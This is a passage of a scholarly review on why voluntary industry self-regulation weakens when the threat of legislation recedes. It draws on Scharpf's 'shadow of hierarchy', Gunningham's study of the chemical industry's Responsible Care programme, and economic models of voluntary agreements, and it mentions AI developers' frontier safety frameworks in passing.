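# The shadow of hierarchy: why voluntary industry self-regulation weakens when regulatory pressure relaxes

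## Voluntary codes and the threat behind them

In industry self-regulation, an industry body or a group of firms sets and administers rules for its own members. Advertisers, commodity exchanges, chemical manufacturers and the professions have all done this, often in fields where a legislature could have written the rules instead. Government may impose binding rules if private actors fail to solve a problem themselves, a possibility political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy. A firm may follow a code that no law requires because it expects a law would be worse for it. If so, its commitment should weaken when a law becomes less likely. Governments sometimes drop or postpone a bill because industry has promised to act (averted legislation), so it matters whether firms keep that promise afterwards.

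### Kinds of voluntary programme

A voluntary programme is any scheme that firms are free to join or leave. These programmes differ considerably in who can change their rules.

Association codes, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care code on safety and the environment, apply to the members of a trade body. Lawyers usually mean something like this by self-regulation. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the law-and-economics literature, describes it as a collective constraint that does not come directly from government and that leads to outcomes firms would not reach individually in the market. The force of these rules varies enormously. Some are formally binding and backed by legal sanctions. Some apply unless a member can show that it met the goal another way. Others are enforced only by ostracism, and some are standards that nobody has to meet.

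Other programmes are agreements that an industry negotiates with government. *ガバナンス・ネットワークと｢ヒエラルキーの影｣* (Kazama 2021), a Japanese review of how scholars have used the idea of the shadow of hierarchy, describes the usual sequence in environmental policy. The government warns that it will legislate if the industry's own efforts fail. It then opens talks and signs an agreement, and the firms work out among themselves how to meet the target. These agreements are convenient to study because the threat is explicit.

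A single firm can also write a policy for itself. AI developers do this when they publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Ogus points out that internal standards may have no legal significance. He argues that nobody needs to enforce them if suppliers compete, consumers know what they are buying, and nobody outside the transaction is harmed. A hotel's standard for clean sheets meets these conditions well enough. A policy on accidents that would injure people who never bought the product fails the last condition, and customer displeasure is then a poor substitute for enforcement.

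Under direct regulation, the state writes the rules and punishes those who break them. Co-regulation lies between direct regulation and voluntary programmes. Industry writes and runs the detailed rules, while government sets minimum standards, oversees the process and can punish violations. Some political scientists reserve "co-regulation" for rules that officials and firms write jointly, and use "regulated self-regulation" when firms make the rules within a framework set by legislation. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, arranges forms of regulation on a scale from public regulation with no private involvement to private self-regulation with no public involvement. She places voluntary agreements close to the private end and classes them as private self-regulation in the shadow of hierarchy.

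In practice, co-regulation and purely voluntary regulation differ in the penalty for breaking a rule. Under co-regulation, a firm faces an existing state sanction, while under a voluntary code it may lose its membership or reputation, but the worst the state can threaten is a law that has not yet been passed.

### Where the phrase comes from

Kazama traces the idea of a shadow of hierarchy to a study of the German federal ministries that the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf published with Renate Mayntz in 1975. Although the ministries were formally hierarchical, their departments spent much of their time negotiating with each other. Scharpf and Mayntz noticed that either side could take a dispute to their common superior. Each knew fairly well whether the superior would back it, and that it could take only a limited number of disputes that far. So they settled, and the settlement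 tended to resemble what the superior would have ordered. Scharpf later described this with the naval term "fleet in being", which refers to warships that constrain the enemy even while they stay in harbour, because they could sail.

He then applied the same reasoning to the state and the interests it deals with. In *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts*, an article on how much a modern state can still get done, Scharpf (1991) wrote of "Verhandlungen im Schatten der Hierarchie", negotiations in the shadow of hierarchy. (Kazama dates the phrase to a 1993 essay, but the German phrase already appears in this 1991 article.) Scharpf meant situations in which the state could decide alone but has strong reasons to want agreement, either because imposing a decision is politically awkward or because officials do not know enough to write a good rule.

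Scharpf argues that the mere possibility of an imposed decision changes how parties bargain. In all bargaining, the parties have to find the arrangement that yields the most in total, which requires candour and shared information. They also have to divide the costs and benefits, which rewards bluffing and delay. These two tasks interfere with each other, so talks drag on, collapse or end in a mediocre agreement. If one party can impose a result, holding out leads to that result instead of preserving the status quo. Stubbornness is then no longer an advantage, and constructive proposals carry more weight. Scharpf adds that this holds even when the imposed result would be worse for everyone at the table, including the state.

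His best illustration, in a footnote, is the European Community's Council of Ministers, which moved from unanimity to qualified-majority voting on some matters. The ministers still voted unanimously, but the possibility of a majority vote led them to agree faster.

Scharpf's 1991 argument, though, is much more about how parties reach an agreement than about whether they keep it. The ministry is a misleading model for keeping agreements, because a minister is still there the next week and the departments will need the minister's support again. A legislature that has extracted a promise from an industry, by contrast, may lose interest, change hands or run out of time. Kazama similarly objects that the constant exchange between superior and subordinate that Mayntz and Scharpf saw inside the ministries has no real counterpart between a state and an industry that increasingly runs its own affairs.

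### Does private governance need the state behind it?

By 2008, Europe had enough experiments with private rule-making to test whether such arrangements work on their own or require legislative and executive decisions in the background. Héritier and Lehmkuhl took up this question in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, the introduction to a collection of case studies. In their account, whether a firm responds to the threat of legislation depends on how likely legislators are to act and what they would do. Background threat is a useful term for the shadow of hierarchy as a firm weighs it, which is the likelihood of the law multiplied by what the law would cost the firm.

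In the collection, Héritier and Sandra Eckert compare two industries that promised the European Commission they would regulate themselves. Makers of PVC plastic acted because they faced the threat of legislation, and the paper industry because it faced the threat of stricter legislation. Campaigns by non-governmental organisations mattered only for PVC. Both industries made their promises under threat even though the Commission was divided, with its environment department preferring a law and its enterprise department content with self-regulation. Héritier and Lehmkuhl note that such a split makes a threat less credible.

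Afterwards, the Commission did not strictly monitor the two schemes or impose sanctions. The plastics scheme was ineffective, which Héritier and Lehmkuhl attribute to the lack of any shadow of hierarchy over its implementation. The paper scheme had no more supervision, but strong market incentives made up for this.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. It covers only two industries, and supervision was missing in both, so neither case shows performance falling *after* a threat recedes. Héritier and Lehmkuhl also measure performance by decisions and first steps, such as money spent or staff hired, not long-run behaviour. The research that Ogus surveys comes a little closer to a comparison over time. Self-regulatory bodies in advertising began to enforce their rules aggressively only where they perceived a threat of public intervention, and other researchers observed the same at commodity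 exchanges.

### Four ferry companies

A threat to an industry does not automatically threaten each firm in it. Suppose four ferry companies serve the same stretch of coast. Passengers cannot tell which boats are well maintained, so they judge all four companies together. Each company can spend 2 million a year on extra safety. Each one that does so raises public trust enough to bring in 1 million a year for every company, including itself.

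If each of the four companies spends 2 million, each receives 4 million, for a net gain of 2 million. A company that quietly stops spending still receives 3 million from the others' efforts, so its net gain rises to 3 million while theirs falls to 1 million each. This is free riding, which means sharing the benefit of others' compliance without paying for it. Every company has the same incentive to free ride, but if they all do, none of them gains anything.

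The incentives change if passengers are so nervous that a single neglected boat ruins confidence in the whole coast. Each company then gains 4 million if all four spend and nothing otherwise, so no company wants to cheat. But a company that spends while another holds back loses its 2 million. This creates an assurance problem, in which each company is willing to spend but may hold back because it cannot be sure the others will spend.

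The remedy for free riding is a penalty, or a benefit that only those who contribute receive. An assurance problem may need only reliable information, such as an inspector's published record of what every company has done. In the economic models that Ogus reviews, an association has its own reason to police members, since one defaulter damages the reputation of the others. The models predict that self-regulation will last where such policing is easy, where there are few local markets, and where customers move easily between suppliers.

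Avoiding a law benefits every company in an industry. If three ferry companies behave well enough to keep the legislature from acting, the fourth escapes the law too, without having spent anything. The threat of a law therefore prevents free riding only when each company believes that its own lapse would lead to a law for everyone, which is easier to believe with four companies than with four hundred. Free riding then becomes an assurance problem, in which each company is willing to comply if it expects the others to, and it remains one as long as the companies take the threat seriously.

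### Exit, dilution and non-compliance

"Backsliding" here covers whatever firms may do once they stop taking the threat of regulation seriously. It takes different forms, so someone who looks for only one can easily conclude that firms haven't backslid.

Exit means leaving the programme. It is usually the easiest form to see, since membership lists and announcements are dated. That visibility may also make it the rarest form, because a firm that leaves has to explain why.

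Dilution means weakening a code's rules. Detecting it requires a close comparison of the old and new versions, because the change may be in a threshold, a definition, or a single word, such as "will" becoming "may". Some revisions are not dilution, since people who run a code learn from experience and can drop a requirement that never did any good. A revision dilutes the code if it allows conduct that the old version ruled out and adds nothing of equal weight to replace what it removed.

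Non-compliance means that members break a code's rules while the rules stay the same. Outsiders need evidence of members' conduct to detect it, because it doesn't show in the membership list or the code's text. That evidence comes from inspections, emissions records, audits or leaks, and may not exist if a programme has no outside monitoring.

The type of voluntary programme matters because a firm that can weaken its rules has little need to break them. A company that wrote its own policy can easily change it, so it would probably weaken the policy rather than violate it. A member of a trade association has to persuade the other members before the code changes, so it may find non-compliance easier. Compliance figures alone can therefore be badly misleading, because an industry that halves its obligations and then meets all of them still reports full compliance.

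### What would count against the claim

The claim to be tested is that a background threat prompts firms to join voluntary programmes and determines how much they spend on them, and that performance falls when the threat recedes. One part of this claim can be true without the others. The plastics case supports the part about joining but doesn't show whether performance, once achieved, later declines.

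The claim would be weaker if many firms joined voluntary codes where no legislature was considering a law, or if spending on compliance stayed level while a bill advanced and then stalled. The strongest evidence against it would be performance that held up for years after the threat had gone. But a company that has built a treatment plant will not tear it down because a bill has failed, so lasting performance is stronger evidence where keeping the promise costs money every year.

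A rival explanation fits much of the same evidence. Töller, whose 2017 study of the pharmaceutical industry Kazama summarises, argues that social pressure, rather than the shadow of hierarchy, leads firms to regulate themselves, because consumers, journalists and campaigners can hurt their reputation. The two explanations are hard to separate because an accident tends to attract journalists and legislators at the same time, and their attention may well fade together too. Cases where only one kind of pressure changes, as when a bill dies while the public is still angry, are more useful for telling them apart.

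Töller's second objection is harder to answer. She argues that governments turn to voluntary agreements because they lack the capacity to regulate, which also means they cannot make a credible threat. Börzel describes a related dilemma in countries with weak states, where private governance is most needed but the government is least able to obtain it by threatening to regulate. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, answer that there are substitutes for the shadow of hierarchy. The paper industry's market incentives look like one. If Börzel and Risse are right, a programme that survives without a threat may depend on such a substitute. The claim that self-regulation weakens when regulatory pressure relaxes would then need to specify which substitutes work before the programme's survival could count for or against it.

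## Gunningham's account of the chemical industry

Responsible Care is a voluntary programme in which chemical companies promise to do more for health, safety and the environment than the law requires. Neil Gunningham, a law professor at the Australian National University, studied it in its early years. In *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, he concluded that the members' commitment was already weakening and that the programme had no means of stopping this. He published the study as a journal article in 1995.

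Gunningham interviewed more than 40 people in Australia, including company staff, the officials who ran the programme, government regulators and community representatives, and about a third as many in the United States. He also read public documents and the trade press. The research continued after the report came out. In *Environmental Management Systems and Community Participation*, Gunningham (1998) counted 49 interviews in Australia, 30 in the United States and 13 in Canada. Interviews like these are good evidence of what worried people in the industry, but much weaker evidence of its emissions.

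### Bhopal and the fear of stricter law

In 1984 about twenty tons of methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India. By Gunningham's figures the gas killed at least 3,000 people and injured some 200,000. The industry could not credibly call Bhopal a freak event, because American plants had 17 accidents between 1964 and 1989 whose chemical releases exceeded Bhopal's in estimated volume and toxicity. In a 1990 American poll only the tobacco industry rated lower than the chemical industry for public acceptability, and more than 60 per cent of the public thought chemical companies very harmful to the environment.

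Gunningham treats the threat of stricter law as a consequence of this distrust. Companies expected a regulatory backlash, but also that towns would refuse new plants and that managers and scientists would look for work elsewhere. Jean Belanger, the president of the Canadian Chemical Producers Association, said openly that if the industry became proactive, it could "lessen demands for that degree of regulation". Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, writes that many industries promised to reduce their environmental impact for the same two reasons: to avoid costly regulation and to placate people who were angry with them.

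Gunningham thinks Responsible Care was more than the advertising campaign sceptics suspected, even though advertising would have cost much less than a safety programme. He argues that a chemical company cannot improve its image for long without improving its conduct, because an explosion is hard to hide and anyone can trace it to the plant's owner. He says there is "some evidence" for this explanation, which depends partly on executives' own accounts of why they acted.

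### What members signed up to

The Canadian association started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and its American counterpart adopted it shortly afterwards. The Australian Chemical Industry Council, the main trade association there, followed in 1989. In his 1998 article, Gunningham reported that the programme operated in 41 countries and reached about 88 per cent of the world's chemical industry by production volume.

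In Australia, the chief executives of more than ninety companies signed a pledge. The council planned eight codes of practice, covering transport, emergency response, waste, warehousing, manufacturing, research, the community's right to know, and "product stewardship" (taking responsibility for a product's safety from design to disposal). Members had to adopt and comply with the codes to stay in the association.

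The right-to-know code went well beyond Australian law. Companies were to tell their neighbours which hazardous substances they stored and how they used and moved them. The United States had required such disclosure by statute since 1986, but Australia had no similar legislation. But the code covered only information that companies already had to prepare for licences or their own management, and it exempted trade secrets.

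A panel of community activists and independent specialists reviewed the draft codes and often changed them substantially. The panel also recommended that companies work with community groups to monitor and audit safety systems, but the industry did not adopt this recommendation. It would have let outsiders check whether members kept their commitments.

### Why large firms gained and small ones did not

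Only about a dozen of the Australian council's roughly ninety members were very large, and ten of those were transnational companies. Gunningham argues that these firms drove the programme because they had the most to gain from it. They had reputations to protect, enough profit to plan ten years ahead, and enough output to spread the cost of new equipment.

The large firms also needed the small ones to behave well because, as Belanger observed, if a paint or plating company mishandled chemicals, the next day's headlines would blame chemicals in general. But the small firms had little reason to do so. Many had thin profits and old plants that were expensive to refit, and many sold to other businesses and had no public image to lose. One industry interviewee predicted that when members realised the codes would cost three billion dollars, they would "drop it like a hot brick".

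The Australian Chemical Specialty Manufacturers Association, which represented soap and detergent makers, joined Responsible Care and then withdrew completely. It complained of the cost and feared that the right-to-know code would force its members to reveal commercially sensitive information. Gunningham adds in a note that disclosure might also have shown customers how cheap the ingredients of some expensive products were. A council of chemical importers and exporters also left.

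Both bodies accounted for a tiny share of the industry's tonnage, so their exit hardly changed the programme's coverage. It still mattered, because small companies often had the worst safety and environmental problems. If the public blames the whole industry for its worst members, a large firm that spends heavily on safety suffers for the conduct of firms that spend nothing, and it also has higher costs than its rivals.

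The chemical industry has the same problem as the ferry companies, but with far more companies, some of them outside the association. Gunningham considers whether this is free riding or an assurance problem. He sees more hope if it is an assurance problem, and thinks it may be, because the leading companies had plainly recognised that they depended on each other. But he accepts that a few opportunists will cheat whatever the rest do, and that their cheating destroys the assurance everyone else needs.

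Large firms had their own internal obstacle, the emphasis on short-term profit. Researchers at Tufts University asked environmental directors and chief executives at 98 large American corporations what kept their companies from doing better on health, safety and the environment, and 53 per cent gave this answer, the most common one. Gunningham draws here on the sociologist Robert Jackall, who heard from one corporate manager that "our horizon is today's lunch". A plant manager whose bonus depends on this year's results will probably have moved to another post before anyone discovers the damage from a postponed repair.

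The one power large companies had over small ones was to stop trading with them. Dow Chemical audited new customers before supplying them with hazardous materials, and it routinely audited its distributors. Gunningham considers product stewardship the most promising part of the programme because it let large companies use this power on firms that had never joined. But a company would hesitate to drop a cheap supplier unless it knew that its competitors would do the same, which is another instance of the assurance problem. Nobody had similar power over the large companies.

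### Self-assessment and expulsion

The Australian council had two people to run Responsible Care. They sent members a form for assessing their own compliance and chased those who did not return it, but nobody checked whether the answers were true.

Gunningham gives a good reason to distrust the chemical industry's favourable reports of its own compliance. The Australian council reported about 40 per cent compliance with the first four codes within one to two years, and the Canadian association said that its members had put about 96 per cent of the required measures in place by the end of 1993. But more than half of the Australian companies said that they had an employee trained in Responsible Care, although no appropriate training course existed in Australia.

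Evidence from outsiders was less favourable. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign group, sent nine questions to 192 plants belonging to members of the American association. By the group's account, only 19 answered them all in the spirit of Responsible Care. The group was hardly neutral, and a plant can ignore a questionnaire and still pollute little. Emissions measurements are a better test, but Gunningham had few. He found that many employees barely knew the programme existed. In the American association's own survey, fewer than 40 per cent of the industry's workers said they were fully familiar with it. A community representative told him that most small companies in the area had never heard of it but were "very much aware of government regulation".

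The association's strongest sanction was expulsion, but officials wanted clear evidence of failure over a considerable period before they would consider it. In North America, where the programme was older, Gunningham could find no documented case of an expulsion. He thinks the associations had to choose between enforcing the codes strictly, which would make more companies leave, and keeping everyone in, which meant settling for what the least willing member would accept.

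For a time, expulsion might have had real consequences in the Australian state of Victoria. Its environment agency said in 1989 that it would watch very closely any company that refused to join Responsible Care or that the association expelled. Gunningham mentions this only in a note, but it is important because the agency was threatening individual firms, whereas a threat of new legislation affects the whole industry, including firms that behave well. Since the association expelled nobody, the threat to watch expelled firms never had a chance to work.

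The associations also lobbied against regulation. For more than four years, the Australian council resisted proposed rules on hazardous substances in workplaces that would have required employers to give workers standard safety data sheets. Government officials told Gunningham that the council first persuaded the responsible agency to make the sheets voluntary. They said it then offered to run the central collection of sheets itself and release them, in confidence, only to poison centres, emergency services and safety authorities. This arrangement kept the information from the workers it was originally meant for. During the same period, the council was promoting a code on the public's right to know.

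In this episode, the association promised voluntary action while working to remove the threat of regulation, and the promise helped its lobbying. This complicates the usual account, in which firms behave well under a threat and relax when it passes. Officials of the Canadian and Australian associations told outsiders that Responsible Care was a matter of ethical commitment and peer pressure, and not really self-regulation. Gunningham notes that they did not stress this when they argued that direct government regulation was no longer necessary.

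### Signs of weakening commitment

In the mid to late 1980s, Gunningham writes, the more responsible companies won arguments within the industry. Memories of Bhopal were vivid, the industry was doing very badly in opinion polls, and environmental groups were demanding tougher laws. By 1994 Bhopal was fading from memory and a recession had cut profits. Environmental groups had lost influence because politicians were preoccupied with the economy. Many of the people he interviewed thought that commitment to Responsible Care was much less evident than before. Anything in the programme that might reduce short-term profit now met substantial opposition, even from many major companies, and he saw firms drifting towards public relations that cost them little.

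Gunningham's explanation is that senior executives can attend to only a few things at once, and that the environment was one of them after Bhopal but often wasn't after the recession. This differs slightly from the idea of a background threat, in which a firm weighs the likelihood of a law against its cost. On Gunningham's account, the board might stop thinking about a law even if it remained just as likely and just as expensive.

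Gunningham fairly calls the evidence "impressionistic", since it consists mainly of people's recollections. Australia adopted Responsible Care only in 1989, so Australians who remembered stronger commitment in the mid to late 1980s were mostly remembering a time before they had any codes to follow, when it was easier to be enthusiastic about the programme.

Gunningham's account also cannot isolate regulation as the cause, because several pressures eased at the same time. A recession alone would lead companies to cut optional spending. Fading memories of Bhopal would reduce public anger and the resulting damage to companies' reputations, whatever legislators intended. Separating these influences would require, for instance, a comparison with an industry that went through the same recession while a bill was still pending. Gunningham makes no such comparison and does not claim to have isolated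 the effect of regulation.

It is unclear how far the threat of regulation had receded. The Australian workplace rules were still pending, and American companies were fighting rules under recent amendments to the Clean Air Act. In his later article, Gunningham described the industry associations as acutely aware that government would come under heavy pressure to act if they did not fix their own problems. He saw few obstacles to making the existing law stricter. By 1994, the sense of emergency may have faded more than the chance of new law.

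Some evidence counts against the view that self-regulation was weakening. On paper the programme was becoming stricter. The Canadian association was testing inspections by teams of four, two with industry experience and two from outside, and in 1993 the American association decided to introduce outside verification as well. These inspectors would examine a company's management systems, not its pollution, so a company could pass without becoming cleaner, but the programme was not being diluted. Gunningham also wrote in 1998 that the industry had significantly improved its environmental performance over the previous decade, citing the American industry's claim to have cut toxic releases by 49 per cent since 1987. American companies had to report those releases by law, so the improvement is weak evidence that the voluntary code worked.

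Gunningham's evidence is stronger for some types of backsliding than for others. He documents that two small associations left, one of which objected to the cost of the codes and to disclosure. He infers non-compliance from unchecked forms, unanswered questionnaires and interviews. His evidence is weakest for the decline in commitment among the large companies, which matters most for his argument. He shows much more convincingly that the programme had no way to hold members if they lost interest.

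### Later work on what keeps firms in line

Gunningham ends his 1994 report by recommending that government back the code with minimum standards and legal penalties. Three years later he was more hopeful about self-regulation. Gunningham and Rees (1997) argued that it can be effective and efficient in at least some settings, and that mainstream theorists of regulation had dismissed it too early. His co-author, Joseph Rees, had studied the American nuclear operators' institute, a self-regulatory body that the 1994 report treats as a rare success. Gunningham and Rees gave weight to the moral norms that can develop within an industry, but they also discussed external pressure and the role of the state, so Gunningham had shifted his emphasis without reversing his position.

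Gunningham came to use the difference between large and small firms to organise his work. A body shop and a transnational chemical company fear different things, even if they pollute with the same solvent. *Leaders & Laggards* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2002) has separate chapters on small and large enterprises, with case studies ranging from car-body repairers and vegetable growers to voluntary programmes in mining.

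With Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, Gunningham then developed a more general account of why firms behave as they do in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003). In a later talk, *Environment Law, Regulation Governance*, Gunningham (2011) explained their idea that a company needs three "licences" to operate. The economic licence is the need to make a profit, which generally pulls environmental performance down. The regulatory licence is what the law requires, and it raises performance to a minimum. The social licence is what neighbours, customers and campaigners will tolerate, and it can push a company with a reputation to protect well above that minimum.

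Gunningham's best example is a North American pulp mill near a city centre. Pulp mills smell terrible, and every other heavy industry had left the area. This mill survived because it had spent years earning its neighbours' trust. Whenever it had a spill, its managers called local community groups before calling the environmental regulator. When Greenpeace came to campaign against the mill, those groups told Greenpeace to leave.

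The licences help make sense of the chemical industry in 1994. The recession had tightened the economic licence, while the social licence had loosened as people forgot Bhopal. The regulatory licence is hard to assess, for the reasons already given. The scheme also partly accommodates Töller's objection that social pressure, not the shadow of hierarchy, leads firms to regulate themselves, because either pressure can lead a firm to act and the two can strengthen each other. Gunningham and Holley (2010), in *Bringing the 'R' Word Back*, point to laws that make companies publish their emissions, since campaigners can use the figures to shame the worst polluters. They add that most small and medium-sized firms escape this scrutiny, so the social licence does little to constrain them.

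### When he adopts the phrase

Gunningham did not describe Responsible Care in terms of the "shadow of hierarchy". The nearest expression in his 1994 report is "bargaining in the shadow of the law", which he applies to the nuclear operators' institute. He meant that the institute could expel a plant operator, leaving the operator to face a government regulator that could already revoke its licence. That is a threat to enforce existing law, whereas the "shadow of hierarchy" usually refers to a law not yet passed.

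Gunningham's earliest known use of the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" is in *The New Collaborative Environmental Governance* (2009), where he stressed the importance of negotiating in that shadow. He put the phrase in quotation marks, as one would a borrowed term, and Eckert and Héritier (2007) had already asked whether industry self-regulation needs such a shadow. His 2009 work examined three Australian cases in which public bodies and private groups shared environmental decisions, not an industry's code for its members. Calling his 1994 study of the chemical industry an analysis of the shadow of hierarchy therefore applies a later term to it. The logic is similar, but the 1994 study put public distrust at the centre and treated the threat of law as one effect of that distrust.

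### Voluntary schemes and the law beneath them

By 2010 Gunningham had again become more sceptical of voluntary programmes. Gunningham and Holley report that several systematic reviews, completed by the late 1990s, had found either few demonstrated benefits or only "soft" ones, such as spreading information and raising awareness. Their paper grew out of a roundtable of officials and academics, and it reports one anonymous participant's opinion that voluntary schemes have value where regulation underpins them.

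In a 2011 talk, Gunningham described Responsible Care as the chemical industry's request that government trust it. He said that industries promising to regulate themselves generally set modest standards and enforced them weakly, and that many firms were free riders. He was more positive about an experiment at an Amoco oil refinery in the United States, where the regulator let the company choose how to cut pollution. The refinery cut it sharply and at lower cost. But he insisted that companies need an incentive to use such freedom well, and that a regulator must still monitor them.

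This later history of voluntary programmes partly conflicts with the earlier one. In 1994 Gunningham presented Responsible Care as a response to the fear of stricter law. In 2011 he presented it as a product of the Reagan and Thatcher years, when governments disliked regulating business and welcomed an alternative. If the second account is right, the threat of stricter law may have been rather weak from the start, which is Töller's other objection to the shadow of hierarchy. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because Gunningham says that public support for environmental law was too strong for even these governments to repeal it. Companies could therefore still fear voters and future governments when the one in office was friendly.

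The same talk contains his clearest evidence that law changes what companies emit. He and his Berkeley colleagues had pollution records for the pulp and paper industry going back about 40 years. Each time a major statute raised the required standard, pollution fell sharply after a short delay and then levelled off. About ten years later another statute would raise the standard, and pollution would fall again. Gunningham gave no figures in the talk, but a pattern that repeats with each new statute is harder to dismiss than interviewees' memories that companies were more committed in an earlier decade.

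This evidence, however, concerns enacted law, not threats. If mills had been responding to the prospect of a statute, pollution should have started to fall while legislators were still debating it, but in his description it fell afterwards. Some mills could have acted earlier, since treatment equipment ordered when a bill looked likely might not have been running until the bill had passed. Pollution also did not rise again between statutes, when political attention had presumably moved elsewhere. The old standards were still in force, and the mills had already bought the equipment.

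## How a threat makes costly promises worth keeping

Gunningham's pulp mills cut their pollution after a statute required it. In the 1990s, economists began to work out when the mere prospect of a statute could have the same effect. They started from the idea that a promise is worth keeping if it costs less than the law it helps to avoid, after allowing for the chance that the law would never have come anyway.

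### Ten firms and a bill

This illustration uses invented numbers. Ten identical firms face a bill that would cost each firm 100 if it became law. Without a voluntary code, the bill has a 0.6 chance of passing, so each firm expects to lose 60. If all ten follow a code, the chance falls to 0.2 and the expected loss to 20. The code cuts each firm's expected loss by 40, so every firm gains if following the code costs it less than 40. If the code costs each firm 30, each is 10 better off on average.

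Then politics shifts, perhaps because an election brings in a party that dislikes regulation. The bill now has a 0.15 chance of passing without the code and a 0.05 chance with it. The code still removes two-thirds of the risk, but the risk is much smaller, so the code saves each firm only 10 and still costs 30.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law without the code | 0.6 | 0.15 |
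| Chance of a law with the code | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| What the code saves each firm | 40 | 10 |
| What the code costs each firm | 30 | 30 |
| Net gain to each firm | 10 | −20 |

The code in this example is no longer worth what it costs, even though its cost, its effectiveness and the managers' views on safety have not changed.

The saving depends on how far the code lowers the chance of a law, so a very strong threat can be as ineffective as a very weak one. If legislators have almost decided to pass a law, and good conduct would only cut the chance from 0.95 to 0.9, the code saves each firm just 5, and firms may as well wait for the law. A code saves firms the most when legislators are undecided and the industry's behaviour could change their decision.

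The example also assumes that money spent on the code is wasted if the law passes anyway, but often some of it would count towards what the law requires. If 20 of the 30 did, a firm with the code would have to spend only 80 more to comply with the law. That makes the code worth another 4 before the shift but only another 1 after it, when the law is less likely to pass.

### What one firm gains by cheating

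A single firm can gain by defecting even when the group loses. If all ten firms contribute equally to the code's effect, one firm's defection raises the chance of a law by about 0.04. The defector loses 4 and saves 30, for a net gain of 26, while the other nine firms lose 4 each, or 36 in total. Keeping that firm compliant takes a penalty or reward worth at least 26, unless the firm believes that its own lapse would raise the chance of a law by 0.3 or more.

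After the political shift, one defection raises the chance of a law by only 0.01 and costs the defector 1. The penalty needed rises slightly, from 26 to 29, because a firm that is one of ten never had much reason of its own to respond to the threat. The shift matters far more to the group, which used to gain from policing its members and would now be better off without the code. If the example is a fair guide, a group facing a fading threat should enforce its rules less strictly and soften them early on, and individual cheating should follow from that.

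An association would probably struggle to impose a penalty of 26. Lenox points out that American antitrust law stops firms from jointly boycotting a competitor, and that fines are likely to worry the antitrust authorities too. A firm can also escape any punishment by resigning, so an association can't impose a penalty greater than what membership is worth to that firm.

Free riding does not necessarily make a code fail, though. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a joint target for cutting emissions or face a tax. They found that some firms still have reason to take part even though others free ride.

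With the ten firms, this might work as follows. Suppose the code lowers the chance of a law only if the industry completes all 300 worth of work, whoever pays for it. Eight firms could do it for 37.5 each, slightly less than the 40 that each saves. Seven firms would have to pay almost 43 each, more than they would save, so they would give up. When exactly eight firms are paying, the whole code would collapse if any of them left, so all eight stay in while the other two pay nothing. After the political shift, all ten firms together save only 100, so no group of them will pay 300.

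### Money already spent

Suppose that a firm spent 22 of the 30 on equipment while the threat was strong and cannot get that money back. Only 8 remains to be paid, for things like inspections, training and maintenance. Once the threat weakens, paying the 8 still saves 10, so the group should keep a code that it would not start today. If the whole cost of 30 fell due each year, the group would be paying 30 to save 10 and should drop the code.

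When a threat fades, companies are therefore likely to drop recurring measures before installed ones. A company will probably cancel an annual audit or leave a safety post empty long before it removes a treatment tank.

The protection lasts only until the equipment wears out, when the firm again faces something close to the original cost. The firm can also still gain by cheating. If it quietly skips the remaining 8, it raises the chance of a law by 0.01 and loses 1, so keeping it in line still takes a penalty of 7, though that is easier to arrange than a penalty of 29.

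### Where the price of a promise comes from

The ten firms took the code's cost as given, but in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) it is the outcome of a negotiation. A regulator bargains over pollution cuts with one firm or a representative of a whole industry. If they fail to agree, there is a fixed probability that the legislature will impose a law. The firm will accept any agreement that costs it less than that probability multiplied by the cost of the law. The regulator will accept any agreement that does more good than it could expect from the same chance of legislation.

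A companion paper, Segerson and Miceli (1997), *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, shows that with a single firm there is always some agreement that suits both sides. For example, the law might have an even chance of passing. The first cuts in pollution are usually the cheapest, so making half the cuts for certain costs the firm less than half of what the full law would. If the first cuts also do the most good, the public gets at least half the benefit. Both sides then prefer the agreement to an even chance of the full law.

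The size of the cuts depends on the probability of legislation, so when a law becomes unlikely, the regulator can still get an agreement, but only for small cuts. The cuts also depend on bargaining power. A regulator who can make a final offer will get the largest cuts the firm would accept, while a firm in that position will offer barely more than the regulator could expect from pursuing legislation. A weak threat may therefore produce as many agreements as a strong one, so counting agreements won't reveal the difference in the cuts.

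### Firms that move before anyone asks

In many industries nobody negotiates. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that cut pollution voluntarily to keep citizens from organising politically. Organising takes time and money, because citizens have to find each other, learn about the issue and pay for a campaign. If they do organise, they and the firms compete to influence the law. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) notes that this model treats lobbying as a function that turns spending into policy, without describing what legislators want.

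Suppose a campaign would cost the citizens 50 and win them a law worth 80, so they will campaign. If the firms first make voluntary cuts worth 40 to the citizens, the law would add only another 40, and the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The firms have avoided the law by giving the citizens half of what they wanted. If organising cost the citizens less, the firms would have to make larger cuts to prevent a campaign.

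Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this using toxic chemical releases across American states. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, reasoning that people who already belong to a group are easier to mobilise. Firms cut releases more where membership was higher, as the model predicts.

This is better evidence than interviewees' recollections, because it compares what firms in different places released. But conservation groups also publicly embarrass companies, so the test can't rule out Töller's rival explanation, that firms act to protect their reputation. States with many conservationists may also enforce existing law more strictly. And comparing strong and weak threats does not show that firms return to their old practices when a strong threat becomes weak. If the sunk-cost argument is right, they often would not, at least for a while.

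### Promises that nobody can enforce

A firm that accepts an agreement may still break it. Glachant notes that economists had generally assumed perfect enforcement, although almost no real agreement between polluters and regulators is legally binding. In his model, the only punishment for breaking an agreement is that the regulator then asks Congress for a law.

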